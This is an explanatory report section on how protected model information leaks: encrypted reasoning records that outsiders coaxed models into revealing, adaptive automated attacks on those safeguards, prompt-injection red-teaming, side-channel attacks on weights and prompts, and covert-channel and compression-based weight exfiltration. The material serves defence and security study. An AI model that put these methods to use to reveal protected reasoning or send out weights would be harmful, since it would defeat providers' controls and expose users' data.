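Some of this information is much bulkier than the rest. At two bytes per weight, the seven-billion-weight LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes. It has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its key-value cache needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ megabytes}$$

for each token, or about half a gigabyte for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. A dump of the accelerator's whole memory would contain both the weights and the cache. Full log-probabilities for a thousand-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 take 200 megabytes, so an operator has little reason to log them routinely. But 10,000 tokens of reasoning fit into about 40 kilobytes of text. A file that small can end up in a log, an error report or a support ticket without anyone noticing.

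The weights' size protects them less inside the machine. A current high-speed connection between an accelerator and its host carries roughly 60 gigabytes a second, enough to copy those 14 gigabytes of weights in about a quarter of a second. Many devices can also read a computer's memory without involving its main processor (direct memory access). A software gate on that processor cannot detect such a transfer. Confidential GPUs address this by encrypting data before it leaves the chip's protected area.

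Backups are one reason access checks must also cover recovery, as Saltzer and Schroeder proposed. A provider may delete a sensitive log from the live system but still have a copy in last month's backup, with the old permissions. Staff access is harder to close off because engineers need to inspect a failing system. A provider can require a second person's approval and send engineers' exports through the gate, but it must leave engineers enough access to repair the service.

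### An encrypted record in the customer's hands

The best-documented cases of 2026 involved the public interface itself. A model that has reasoned about a question may need its earlier reasoning when the customer sends a follow-up. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted record of that reasoning, and the software returns it with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The customer can't read the record, so the interface appears to release none of the reasoning.

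In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that outsiders had got models to reveal protected reasoning from such records in another session. OpenAI said nobody had broken its encryption. According to Johnson, OpenAI also says other companies' models have the same vulnerability. Independent researchers had already found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After they told the companies, their attacks stopped working, Tom's Hardware reports.

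Encryption hid the contents from the customer but not from the model, which had to read them to continue its work. A record that the service will open for anyone who presents it resembles a bearer credential. Its secrecy then depends on how reliably training and filters, rather than cryptography, keep the contents out of the model's output.

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives scores from OpenAI's internal study that indicate how much this reasoning helps a copier. One of the two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The "largest budget" allowed the student about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count.

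| Training and answering budget | Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, largest budget | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Fine-tuning, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning added, largest budget | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Reinforcement learning added, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
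| Reinforcement learning added, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

After both training stages, the student without the exact reasoning still reached 70 to 80 per cent of the other student's score at the largest budget.

### Tying a record to its origin

The repairs restrict who can use a record and where. KultureGeek reports that only the organisation that made the original request can use a reasoning record from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Tribune reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections between users, workspaces, organisations and model families. OpenAI also closed a pathway that could have let someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents.

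Tying a record to an organisation makes it useless to an outsider who steals it, but does less to stop a customer from misusing the organisation's own records. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that came after it, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic introduced a related restriction with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 that stops API accounts opened since 31 August from altering certain parts of the earlier context. Starting with new accounts spares existing customers a sudden change, but mediation is complete only when a rule applies to every account.

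Cryptographers have a standard tool for this kind of binding, called authenticated encryption with associated data. It encrypts a message together with a check on facts about its origin. If $r$ is the reasoning, $k$ the provider's key, $o$ the organisation, $m$ the group of models allowed to read it and $h$ the conversation so far, the record is

$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_k\big(r;\; o,\, m,\, H(h)\big)$$

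where $H$ produces a short fingerprint, as in Das's design. To open the record, the service must supply the same organisation, model group and conversation. If any of them differs, decryption fails and the model never receives the reasoning. A provider could achieve the same effect with ordinary access checks, but either way a copy of the record is no longer enough.

Both companies also stop older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' reasoning. This repair matters because an attacker can choose the easiest reader. Let $q_i$ be the chance that model $i$ reveals a record it is able to open. Across all the models, the attacker's chance is

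$$q = \max(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n)$$

Suppose a new model reveals a record in 0.2 per cent of attempts and an old one reveals it in 54 per cent. As long as both have access to the record, an attacker can use the old model and succeed in 54 per cent of attempts, however good the new one is. A provider can retire the old model, improve it or remove its access to the records. OpenAI has begun to add some of its newer protections to GPT-6 Astra as well.

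A model can also reveal its reasoning outside its answer, through the values it sends to a tool such as an external database, which somebody may be able to read. In its September account, OpenAI said it had already begun to hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning, but that attacks involving tools still required additional checks. By November, its classifiers were examining the values sent to tools as well as the text of answers.

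Partner-hosted deployments are harder to protect because another company runs part of the system. In September OpenAI said its next step was to give them the same protections as its own products. A partner may have its own logs, account checks and update schedule, so a fix to OpenAI's own platform does not automatically reach the partner's customers. Since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policies have also required prior approval for services that connect third parties directly to its models. OpenAI can therefore cut off an unapproved reseller for breaking the rule, but the rule does not technically block the reseller's requests.

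This protection also affects honest developers. Many shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with summaries or trimming the results that tools return. On the new models, the service discards any reasoning that comes after such an edit. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes time, costs money and may lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, or to use its own compression feature, which preserves the reasoning.

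### From 54 per cent to 0.2

OpenAI tested its repairs with automated attackers that changed their approach in response to what the target did. Six different models played the attacker, and they saw only what an outside user would see. OpenAI reports the average success rate for reasoning from an earlier prompt. Asianet Newsable and 日本時事新聞 both give a second pair of figures, for reasoning that the model was producing in the current request:

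| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning in the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each success yielded one usable record, a copier who wanted 1,000 of them would have needed about 1,850 attempts on earlier reasoning at the old rate, and would need 500,000 at the new rate. For current reasoning, the number would rise from about 4,400 to about 111,000. Increases this large matter, particularly when the provider is also looking for groups of linked accounts.

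Reasoning in the current request used to be better protected than reasoning from earlier requests, but it is now less protected. A likely reason is that restrictions on carrying records between conversations can only protect reasoning from earlier requests. Protecting reasoning in the current request depends more on the model's training and on the filters that inspect its output.

OpenAI measured these rates itself. The model changed along with the safeguards, so the comparison can't show how much any one repair contributed. The average over six attackers could also hide differences between them, since five that never succeed and one that succeeds 1.2 per cent of the time would produce the same 0.2 per cent. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not publish how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests, whereas Anthropic did for its classifiers.

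Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two attack tools tried to hijack a small Qwen model with instructions hidden in the material it read. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on attacks they had not seen. In its worst test, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed 11. The researchers think the first tool had mostly found rewordings of a few tricks.

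That was a small experiment on a different problem, and OpenAI used six attackers rather than one. The experiment is still a reason to ask how many distinct methods the attackers tried in an adaptive test, since a success rate does not show this. Attackers limited to an outside user's view also could not find reasoning in a crash dump or a backup.

### Why the inventory stays open

An inventory of paths describes a product at one moment, and providers constantly add features. For example, OpenAI recommends a feature that compresses conversations to save space. Before the repairs, outside researchers reported weaknesses involving this compression that might have let protected information out, and OpenAI confirmed them. Any new tool, partner or diagnostic report could also open a path, and an engineer who adds one may not know that it handles protected information.

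In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems whose rules let users create new objects and pass on permissions. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a particular permission can reach someone who should not have it. If users can't create anything new, an algorithm can decide this, though it may take an impractical amount of computation. Engineers can still prove that a particular, carefully restricted design is safe, but the proof covers only the design they described, and a change to the product can make that description wrong.

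Testing can reveal a path that the inventory missed. A provider can plant a distinctive phrase in protected reasoning, run the service through ordinary use, crashes and maintenance, and then search every log, backup and partner system for the phrase. This search finds verbatim copies but would miss a summary or translation, because equivalent information can appear without the phrase. If 3,000 independent attempts of one kind all fail, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate for that kind is below about 0.1 per cent, but this bound doesn't apply to paths that nobody tried.

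日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them after every change to their defences. This is sensible because updates can reintroduce old vulnerabilities, but it tests only for those that someone has already found.

A provider can make a forgotten path less dangerous by encrypting protected information everywhere except where a component needs to read it, so that a stray log contains only ciphertext. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should refuse access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. The provider then mainly has to track which components can decrypt the data, and there are far fewer of these than places the data might go. The 2026 cases show that the provider must include every model that can open a record, and must protect each of these models against revealing what it reads.

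Attestation can help enforce such a list. The provider can give decryption keys only to machines that have debugging switched off and whose signed measurements match a version its security team has reviewed. An update changes the measurement, so the machine loses access until the team has reviewed the new version. The reviewers can still miss an exit, and attestation doesn't cover anything that takes no part in it, such as a backup tape, a partner's support portal or an engineer's laptop.

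## What do timing, power use and network traffic give away?

Computation has side effects even when a provider closes every path data can take. A chip draws current, gives off weak radio waves, takes time and competes with its neighbours for memory, and all of these can depend on the numbers it is processing. Someone who measures them may be able to infer the model's architecture, some of its weights or what its users are writing, without ever receiving a copy of the data. Published attacks have been much better at revealing architectures and facts about prompts than weights.

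### Why computation leaves traces

A chip stores numbers as bits, and switching a bit takes a small electric charge. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) use two simple models of this effect. One assumes that the measured signal grows with the number of 1s in a value, and the other assumes that it grows with the number of bits that change when one value overwrites another.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs that an observer knows, and its power use follows the first model. The observer suspects that the weight is 3, 5 or 9 and counts the 1s that each guess would produce:

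| Input | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if it is 5 | 1s if it is 9 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.9 |

The measurements correlate at 0.99 with the predictions for a weight of 5, compared with 0.01 for 3 and 0.40 for 9, so the weight is almost certainly 5. An observer needs to know the inputs to make these predictions.

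In a real chip, many other operations run at the same time, and their noise hides the signal. Averaging $n$ measurements reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so if the signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise, it takes about a million measurements to reduce the noise to the signal's level.

A network's architecture is easier to detect than its weights. A larger layer keeps the chip busy for longer whatever its weights are, while changing one weight alters only a few of the many bits being processed. This is why measurements made with cheap equipment or from a distance often reveal a network's architecture but not its weights.

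### With a sensor near the chip

Researchers have used measurements of timing and power use to attack smartcards since the 1990s. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied the same approach to a small network of fully connected layers. They measured power use, electromagnetic signals and reaction time, and from these recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. Once they knew the architecture, they could recover an input from a single measurement. They attacked microcontrollers, which run at a small fraction of a GPU's speed and do far less at once.

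The first attacks on GPUs revealed only a network's architecture. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered it using a three-dollar magnetic sensor on the GPU's power cable. Work on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras, has had a similar aim. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which proposes a defence for these chips, cites TPUXtract, a framework by Kurian and colleagues for extracting hyperparameters. These are design choices such as the type and size of each layer.

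*BarraCUDA* then recovered weights from the GPUs of two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. The boards were running a version of an image classifier called EfficientNetB0. The attacker had a probe next to the chip, knew the architecture and could practise on an identical board. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, later attacked Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern GPUs.

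| Source | Target | Weights and biases recovered | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, first two layers of EfficientNetB0 | 9,564 | up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, first layer of EfficientNetB0 | 316 | up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, first layer of a two-layer network | 288 | about 100,000 on average |

Collecting the measurements from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and the analysis took six minutes per weight. The later attack needed fewer measurements because it modelled the combined power use of a group of parallel threads instead of one thread. It also drew several clues to the same weight from a single run, because a network multiplies each weight by many different inputs. With three clues combined, the attack needed only about 10,000 measurements to recover one weight.

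*Kraken* also includes the closest thing to a physical attack on a language model's weights. The researchers placed an antenna one metre from a consumer GPU, an RTX 4090, with a sheet of glass in between, while the GPU ran Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices from 5,106 candidate values, assuming that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

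This is evidence that weights affect the signal at that distance, but it is far from extraction. An attacker who did not know the other seven weights would face up to $2^{44}$ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the distant signal is not yet practical. The number of tokens the model generated, by contrast, was clearly visible in the signal.

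Other researchers have used physical access to target users' data. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) aims to extract output tokens and prompts from language models on small devices, which would breach users' privacy without exposing the model.

### From inside the same machine

An observer can also learn about a model without an antenna, by running a program on the same computer. Processors keep recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, and delays in one program often reveal what another program sharing the cache has used. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used this to count a network's matrix multiplications and estimate the size of the matrices. The attack did not reveal the weights, but for VGG, a family of image classifiers, it reduced the possible architectures from more than $10^{35}$ to 16.

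In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a neural network running in a trusted execution environment, an Intel SGX enclave. SGX encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The attacker was that administrator, and could feed the network chosen inputs and count the instructions it executed between memory accesses.

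The leak came from the exponential function, which many networks use. In SGX's standard library, the function takes a shortcut when its input exceeds about 88.72, because the result would be too large to store. Suppose a neuron multiplies its only input by a secret weight $w$, with no bias, and the shortcut begins when the input reaches 40. Then

$$40w = 88.72 \quad\text{so}\quad w = 2.218$$

A neuron with 11 inputs and a bias has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 such equations. The calculation is much like the one for logistic regression, except that the attacker uses the instruction count and doesn't need to see the network's output.

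The network in the experiment predicted insurance costs, and its first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,200 weights and biases in total. With 24,000 queries, or about 20 for each weight or bias, the average error fell below 1 per cent. The largest error was still about 560 times the average, so a few values remained badly wrong. In a second, smaller network, the researchers recovered the first layer but not the second. That network's neurons output only values between 0 and 1, which limits what an attacker can feed into the next layer, and the measurements did not show the signs the researchers needed.

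The enclave was genuine and ran the intended software, so attestation would have found nothing wrong. Intel leaves it to developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Spielman and colleagues note that other researchers have achieved the same kind of close observation on the newer environments from AMD and Intel that protect whole virtual machines. *SparSEEty* (2026) cites another attack, HyperTheft, that takes weights from protected networks by watching how their encrypted memory changes. *SparSEEty* itself targets tokens in services that save work by skipping inactive parts of a model. (Forging attestation or tapping the memory bus is a different kind of attack, because it defeats the protection itself.)

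Two studies from late 2026 examined data-centre GPUs. In one, *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) attacked Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. Nvidia lets an operator divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share the software that moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. A customer in one partition can infer what a neighbour is doing by measuring delays in moving its own data.

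The researchers recorded these delays while 20 language models ran alongside, and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its accuracy reached 94 per cent. When they trained it on one provider's machines and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. However, recognising a known model from a list of 20 is much easier than working out an unknown one. The test across providers also relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which is rare in a service that keeps its model loaded for weeks.

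Nazaraliyev and colleagues could also estimate how many tokens a small Gemma model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, though they used only 20 prompts and ran one request at a time. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, because the leak was coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. Nvidia has a point that the leak is too coarse to expose a model's weights, but a customer may still care that another customer can estimate how much text it is processing.

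In the other study, each customer had a whole GPU. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that two GPUs can still affect each other when both use the host computer's memory. An observer on one GPU times reads of its own data, which slow down when the model on the other GPU writes to many different parts of that memory. The length of each slowdown shows how long the model spent on an answer.

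The observer ranked answers by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99) across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For models that refuse briefly and answer at length, the observer could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups). The complete attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started models. It also needs a steady flow of data from the GPU to the host, and a production system that sent data in bursts did not leak measurably.

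### From the other end of a connection

Encryption hides the content of packets from an observer on the network but normally leaves their sizes and timing visible. Chat services commonly send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Longer words make larger packets, so the sequence of sizes and pauses depends on the text.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on such sequences from 28 language models to recognise whether a conversation was about a particular topic. Many of the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 per cent is perfect. They also considered an observer watching traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For many models, the classifier could pick out 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations on a sensitive topic such as money laundering without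 any false alarms. An internet provider or a government could learn a lot about someone this way, but nothing about the model's weights.

Response times can also reveal facts about the model. Services often keep the cached state of recent prompts, so a prompt that begins like an earlier one gets a faster reply. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared this cache among all users. A user could therefore guess a prompt, send it and learn from a fast reply that someone else had probably sent it before. *CacheProbe* (2026) applies similar audits to gateways, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models.

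Gu and colleagues also found evidence in this timing that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Each token's cached state in such a model depends only on the tokens before it, so two prompts with the same beginning can share that part of the cache even if they end differently. In a model that reads text in both directions, a different ending changes the state of every token, so the cache can't be reused. Giving each user a separate cache would hide other people's prompts, but a user could still run this test with their own prompts.

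The finding identifies a family of designs but does not reveal individual weights. If an observer learns only the length of each answer, and lengths range from 1 to 4,096 tokens, each answer reveals at most $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits. Lengths depend mostly on the prompt, but even if they depended only on the weights, collecting the 112 billion bits of the seven-billion-weight LLaMA would take more than nine billion answers.

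### Could anyone steal a frontier model this way?

Nobody appears to have published a side-channel attack that recovers all the weights of even a small language model, let alone a frontier-scale one. None of the experiments above recovered more than 9,564 weights. At six minutes per weight, recovering seven billion weights would take one machine about 80,000 years. An attacker could divide the work among many machines, but frontier models have far more than seven billion weights. Horvath and colleagues considered extracting even all of EfficientNetB0 to be beyond their own resources, but within those of a well-funded company or state.

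*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* argues that extracting a model's weights through power analysis is harder than people may think. Someone attacking a smartcard may need to recover only a 16-byte cipher key, and can check it by decrypting a message, whereas a model has billions of weights to recover. To predict the inputs to a deeper layer, an attacker must also know the weights of the layers before it, so errors carry forward.

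Language models are also harder targets because a user cannot freely choose the numbers that enter the network. On the image networks, the attackers often simplified the problem by setting chosen inputs to zero, but a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers.

Batching also makes the attack harder. A commercial service processes many customers' requests together to save money, so most of the prompts in a batch belong to strangers, and their effect on the signal is noise that the attacker cannot predict. On the Jetson Orin Nano, going from one input at a time to 16 raised the number of measurements needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000, but the attacker in that experiment knew every input, so the result may understate how much batching protects a commercial service.

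Data-centre hardware is also noisier. A data-centre GPU has many more processing units than a Jetson board, and Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker might need several probes to cover them. A large model also runs on several GPUs, each of which handles only part of the work. Few outsiders could get a probe near any of them because data centres guard their servers, but an employee or a cloud operator might be able to.

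Small customised models are at greater risk. A developer who adapts an open model with LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and anyone can download the rest. A modest LoRA setting adds about 4.2 million weights to a seven-billion-weight LLaMA. At six minutes per weight, 100 machines could extract them in about half a year if the attack worked as well on a language model as on an image classifier. Nobody has shown that it does, but the number of measurements per weight fell sharply between *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*. Developers have more reason to worry if they put such a model in a device that customers take home than if they keep it in a guarded building.

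### What the defences cost

Constant-time code executes the same instructions and touches the same memory whatever values it handles, which removes leaks like the one in the exponential function. Cryptographic libraries commonly use such code on purpose, but Spielman and colleagues say machine-learning libraries are secure mostly by luck. In one TensorFlow library, the ReLU function leaked under one compiler setting and not under another. On processors that handle several numbers per instruction, PyTorch's softmax did not leak, but its sigmoid did. Those instructions exist for speed, so protecting softmax this way did not slow it down. Spielman and colleagues did not measure how much a deliberate rewrite would slow the code.

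Constant-time code does not stop power leaks, because the chip's power use still depends on the values it processes. Masking addresses this by splitting a secret weight $w$ into two random-looking parts, $r$ and $w-r$, and multiplying each by the input. Neither part alone reveals $w$. But masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, which would be very expensive for a company that already spends heavily on computing.

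Shuffling, which carries out the multiplications in a random order, may add less overhead. If a weight can appear in any of nine positions, the correlation at each position falls to about a ninth, and the attacker needs roughly 81 times as many measurements unless they can combine the positions. A metal shield would block the signal that *Kraken* picked up at a distance, but it would not stop an attacker from using a probe inside the case.

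Padding makes network packets larger to hide their true size. If there are $k$ possible packet sizes, each packet's size reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits about the text, so making every packet the same size reveals nothing through size. Padding 4-byte pieces of text to 16 bytes would quadruple the amount of text data sent, which may be acceptable for chat, where the text is small. Sending tokens in batches leaves fewer packets for an observer to analyse, but the user waits longer for each update. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and sends ten at a time would update the screen every fifth of a second.

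McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, token batching and injected dummy packets. Each made their attack less effective, but none stopped it. Like other noise, random padding partly averages out over a long answer. Even if all packets are the same size, an observer can tell when an answer starts and ends unless the service also sends dummy traffic at other times.

Isolation removes the shared component that causes the leak. Song and colleagues found that a neighbour using the same memory controller delayed the observer's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds, while one using a different controller changed read times by less than one nanosecond. Giving customers separate controllers reduced the attacker to guessing, but a server with two controllers could then host only two customers who distrust each other. A second defence, which makes the model's memory traffic touch a similar range of addresses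 regardless of what the model is doing, also reduced the attacker to guessing. For the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own counters and its own share of the driver, which would require changes by Nvidia.

Confidential computing on GPUs can add little overhead, but it provides encryption and isolation, not protection against side channels. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), recent measurements suggest that Nvidia's H100 runs almost as fast with it as without it under the right workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that software and configuration changes can remove most of the overhead on the newer chips.

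### Why a release gate misses the leak

The gate that Das proposes checks data that someone presents for release. It can't fingerprint, count or refuse a delay or a change in power use, because neither reaches it as data. In his example, the gate withholds the log-probabilities for request 101, but the model may already have computed them. If so, any trace of that computation has already reached whoever was measuring the chip. When a provider can tell in advance that it will refuse to release some information, and the model doesn't need that information to write the answer, it is therefore better not to compute it.

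A gate at the network boundary could send packets at fixed sizes and intervals. But most of the network evidence concerns ordinary text, which may bypass the gate in Das's design, so the provider would have to do this for all its traffic. That would not stop leaks to an antenna near the GPU or to a neighbouring program timing its own memory accesses. It also would not stop a program inside the system from creating a covert channel by deliberately varying its power use or memory traffic.

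## How much can be sent out through a hidden channel?

An attacker who controls a program inside the serving system can use it to send the weights out deliberately, hidden in traffic the provider expects to see, rather than wait for accidental leaks. Almost no useful system can prevent this completely, so the practical question is how fast the data can leave.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to its owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a calculation error, which leaves evidence in the program's results.

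Lampson listed ways for the data to escape. The program could write them to a file that its owner can read. It could hide a few bits, or tens of bits, in the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. (The token counts in a modern API bill could be used the same way.) The program could also vary how much it computes and reads from disk, and another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last path a covert channel, and he called the bill a legitimate channel because it is supposed to go out.

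For a model provider, the serving software is the untrusted program, the weights are the confidential data, and the answers are a legitimate channel, like the bill.

Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He thought it impractical, because even a request to the operating system can leak something. He proposed instead to let the customer fix in advance everything that enters these channels. The customer would calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its behaviour matched a set pattern. Sending network packets of fixed size at fixed intervals applies the same idea.

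Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing covert channels seems to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. To close a timing channel, the system would have to give each program a clock that depends only on that program's activity, but the program's user can always look at a clock on the wall. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much the channel can carry.

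### Why a useful model fails the strict test

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what it would mean for nothing to leak. They called the property noninterference. In the summary by SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For a program $f$ with a secret $s$ and a public input $x$, this means

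$$f(s, x) = f(s', x) \quad \text{for all } s,\ s' \text{ and } x$$

Changing the secret must never change the output.

To satisfy noninterference for its weights, a model would have to give the same answers with its trained weights as with random ones. Training would then be pointless, so a useful model cannot satisfy it.

It can do so for other secrets. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training data. A company might want to train a programming assistant on all its code, although each engineer may read only some of it. The paper's design trains a separate module, called an expert, on each project. When an engineer sends a request, the system uses only the experts for projects that the engineer may see. The software that chooses and combines the experts must also ignore the forbidden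 projects, because its choices could otherwise reveal something about them. With both restrictions in place, the answer does not depend on what the forbidden projects contain.

Tiwari and colleagues built this into two older language models, GPT-2 and OPT. With the experts running in parallel, it added at most 1.9 per cent to the response time. The models predicted text 38 to 62 per cent better than with training on public data alone. The design protects training data from users but not the weights from a compromised server, which could send out any expert it holds.

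*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) also builds the protection into the model. It covers adapters, such as LoRA weights, that an outside publisher supplies for an open model. The publisher constructs the adapter so that it reads only information a chosen safety monitor can also see, and supplies a mathematical proof of this. The proof rules out one kind of hidden channel inside the model, but not theft by the server that runs the model.

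### From bits to days

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a receiver can recover data with as few errors as desired. If a sender can choose freely among $M$ signals that the receiver never confuses, each signal carries $\log_2 M$ bits. Noise reduces this. Suppose the sender transmits single bits and the receiver misreads a fraction $e$ of them at random. The capacity is then

$$C = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

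bits per signal. With 11 per cent errors, it is about half a bit, and with 40 per cent errors about 0.03 bits. It reaches zero only at 50 per cent, when the receiver might as well toss a coin. Lampson made the same point about a program's effect on its neighbours' speed. However small the effect, it can carry a reliable message as long as it is not zero. Adding noise therefore slows a thief down without stopping the theft.

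The time needed to send a secret is its size divided by the capacity. A model with a trillion weights of 4 bits each has four trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. The other secrets in this table are much smaller:

| Secret | Size | At 1 million bits a second | At 1,000 bits a second | At 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion 4-bit weights | 500 GB | 46 days | 127 years | 127,000 years |
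| A LoRA adapter with 4.2 million 16-bit weights | 8.4 MB | 67 seconds | 19 hours | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 40 kB | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes | 3.7 days |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | under a millisecond | 0.3 seconds | 256 seconds |

A limit of 1,000 bits a second would protect the trillion weights for longer than anyone is likely to want them, but a 256-bit key would leak in a fraction of a second. To keep the key secret for a year, a provider would have to hold the leak below one bit every 34 hours. Changing the key often is more realistic. If the provider replaces it every minute, a leak of one bit a second reveals at most 60 of the 256 bits, and nobody could guess the rest.

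The weights may also be easier to move than the file size suggests. A provider compresses a model only as far as it can without slowing it down, but a thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. They then restored it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text used in its pretraining. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by only 1.6 per cent. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the restored model's knowledge had come from the compressed file.

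At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would shrink to 144 gigabytes and take 13 days to send at a million bits a second. Brown and colleagues suggest that large models may compress to as little as 0.1 bits per weight, which would cut the time to 28 hours. This estimate comes from comparing compressed weights with the originals, not from testing a restored model of that size. Their result for a model with 7 billion weights was also less impressive. At 1.52 bits per weight, and with a twentieth as much repair training, it scored 48.5 per cent on the multiple-choice test, where guessing would get 25.

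A shorter transfer also gives the provider less time to notice. If the chance of detection is $p$ each day and the theft takes $T$ days, Brown and colleagues put the chance of success at

$$(1-p)^T$$

With a 5 per cent chance of detection each day, a theft that takes 46 days succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while one that takes 13 days succeeds about half the time.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with the release of Claude Opus 4. These limit the rate at which data can leave the secure environment where it keeps model weights. Because the weights are so large, an attempt to send them out should be noticeable, and Anthropic's security systems can then block the transfer. The company hopes to lower the limits until stealing weights undetected becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise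 significantly compromised its systems. The announcement gives no figure for the limits, which are among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also lists a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data its internal systems were sending and where, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. A provider needs much the same information to make sure that no route bypasses a release gate.

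A tight limit suits a machine that stores weights and has little need to send anything to the internet, but servers that answer customers have to send data constantly. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A service that sends out 500 gigabytes a day sends as much data each day as the trillion-weight model contains. The provider can't set the limit below what its customers need, and images, voice and video will raise that amount.

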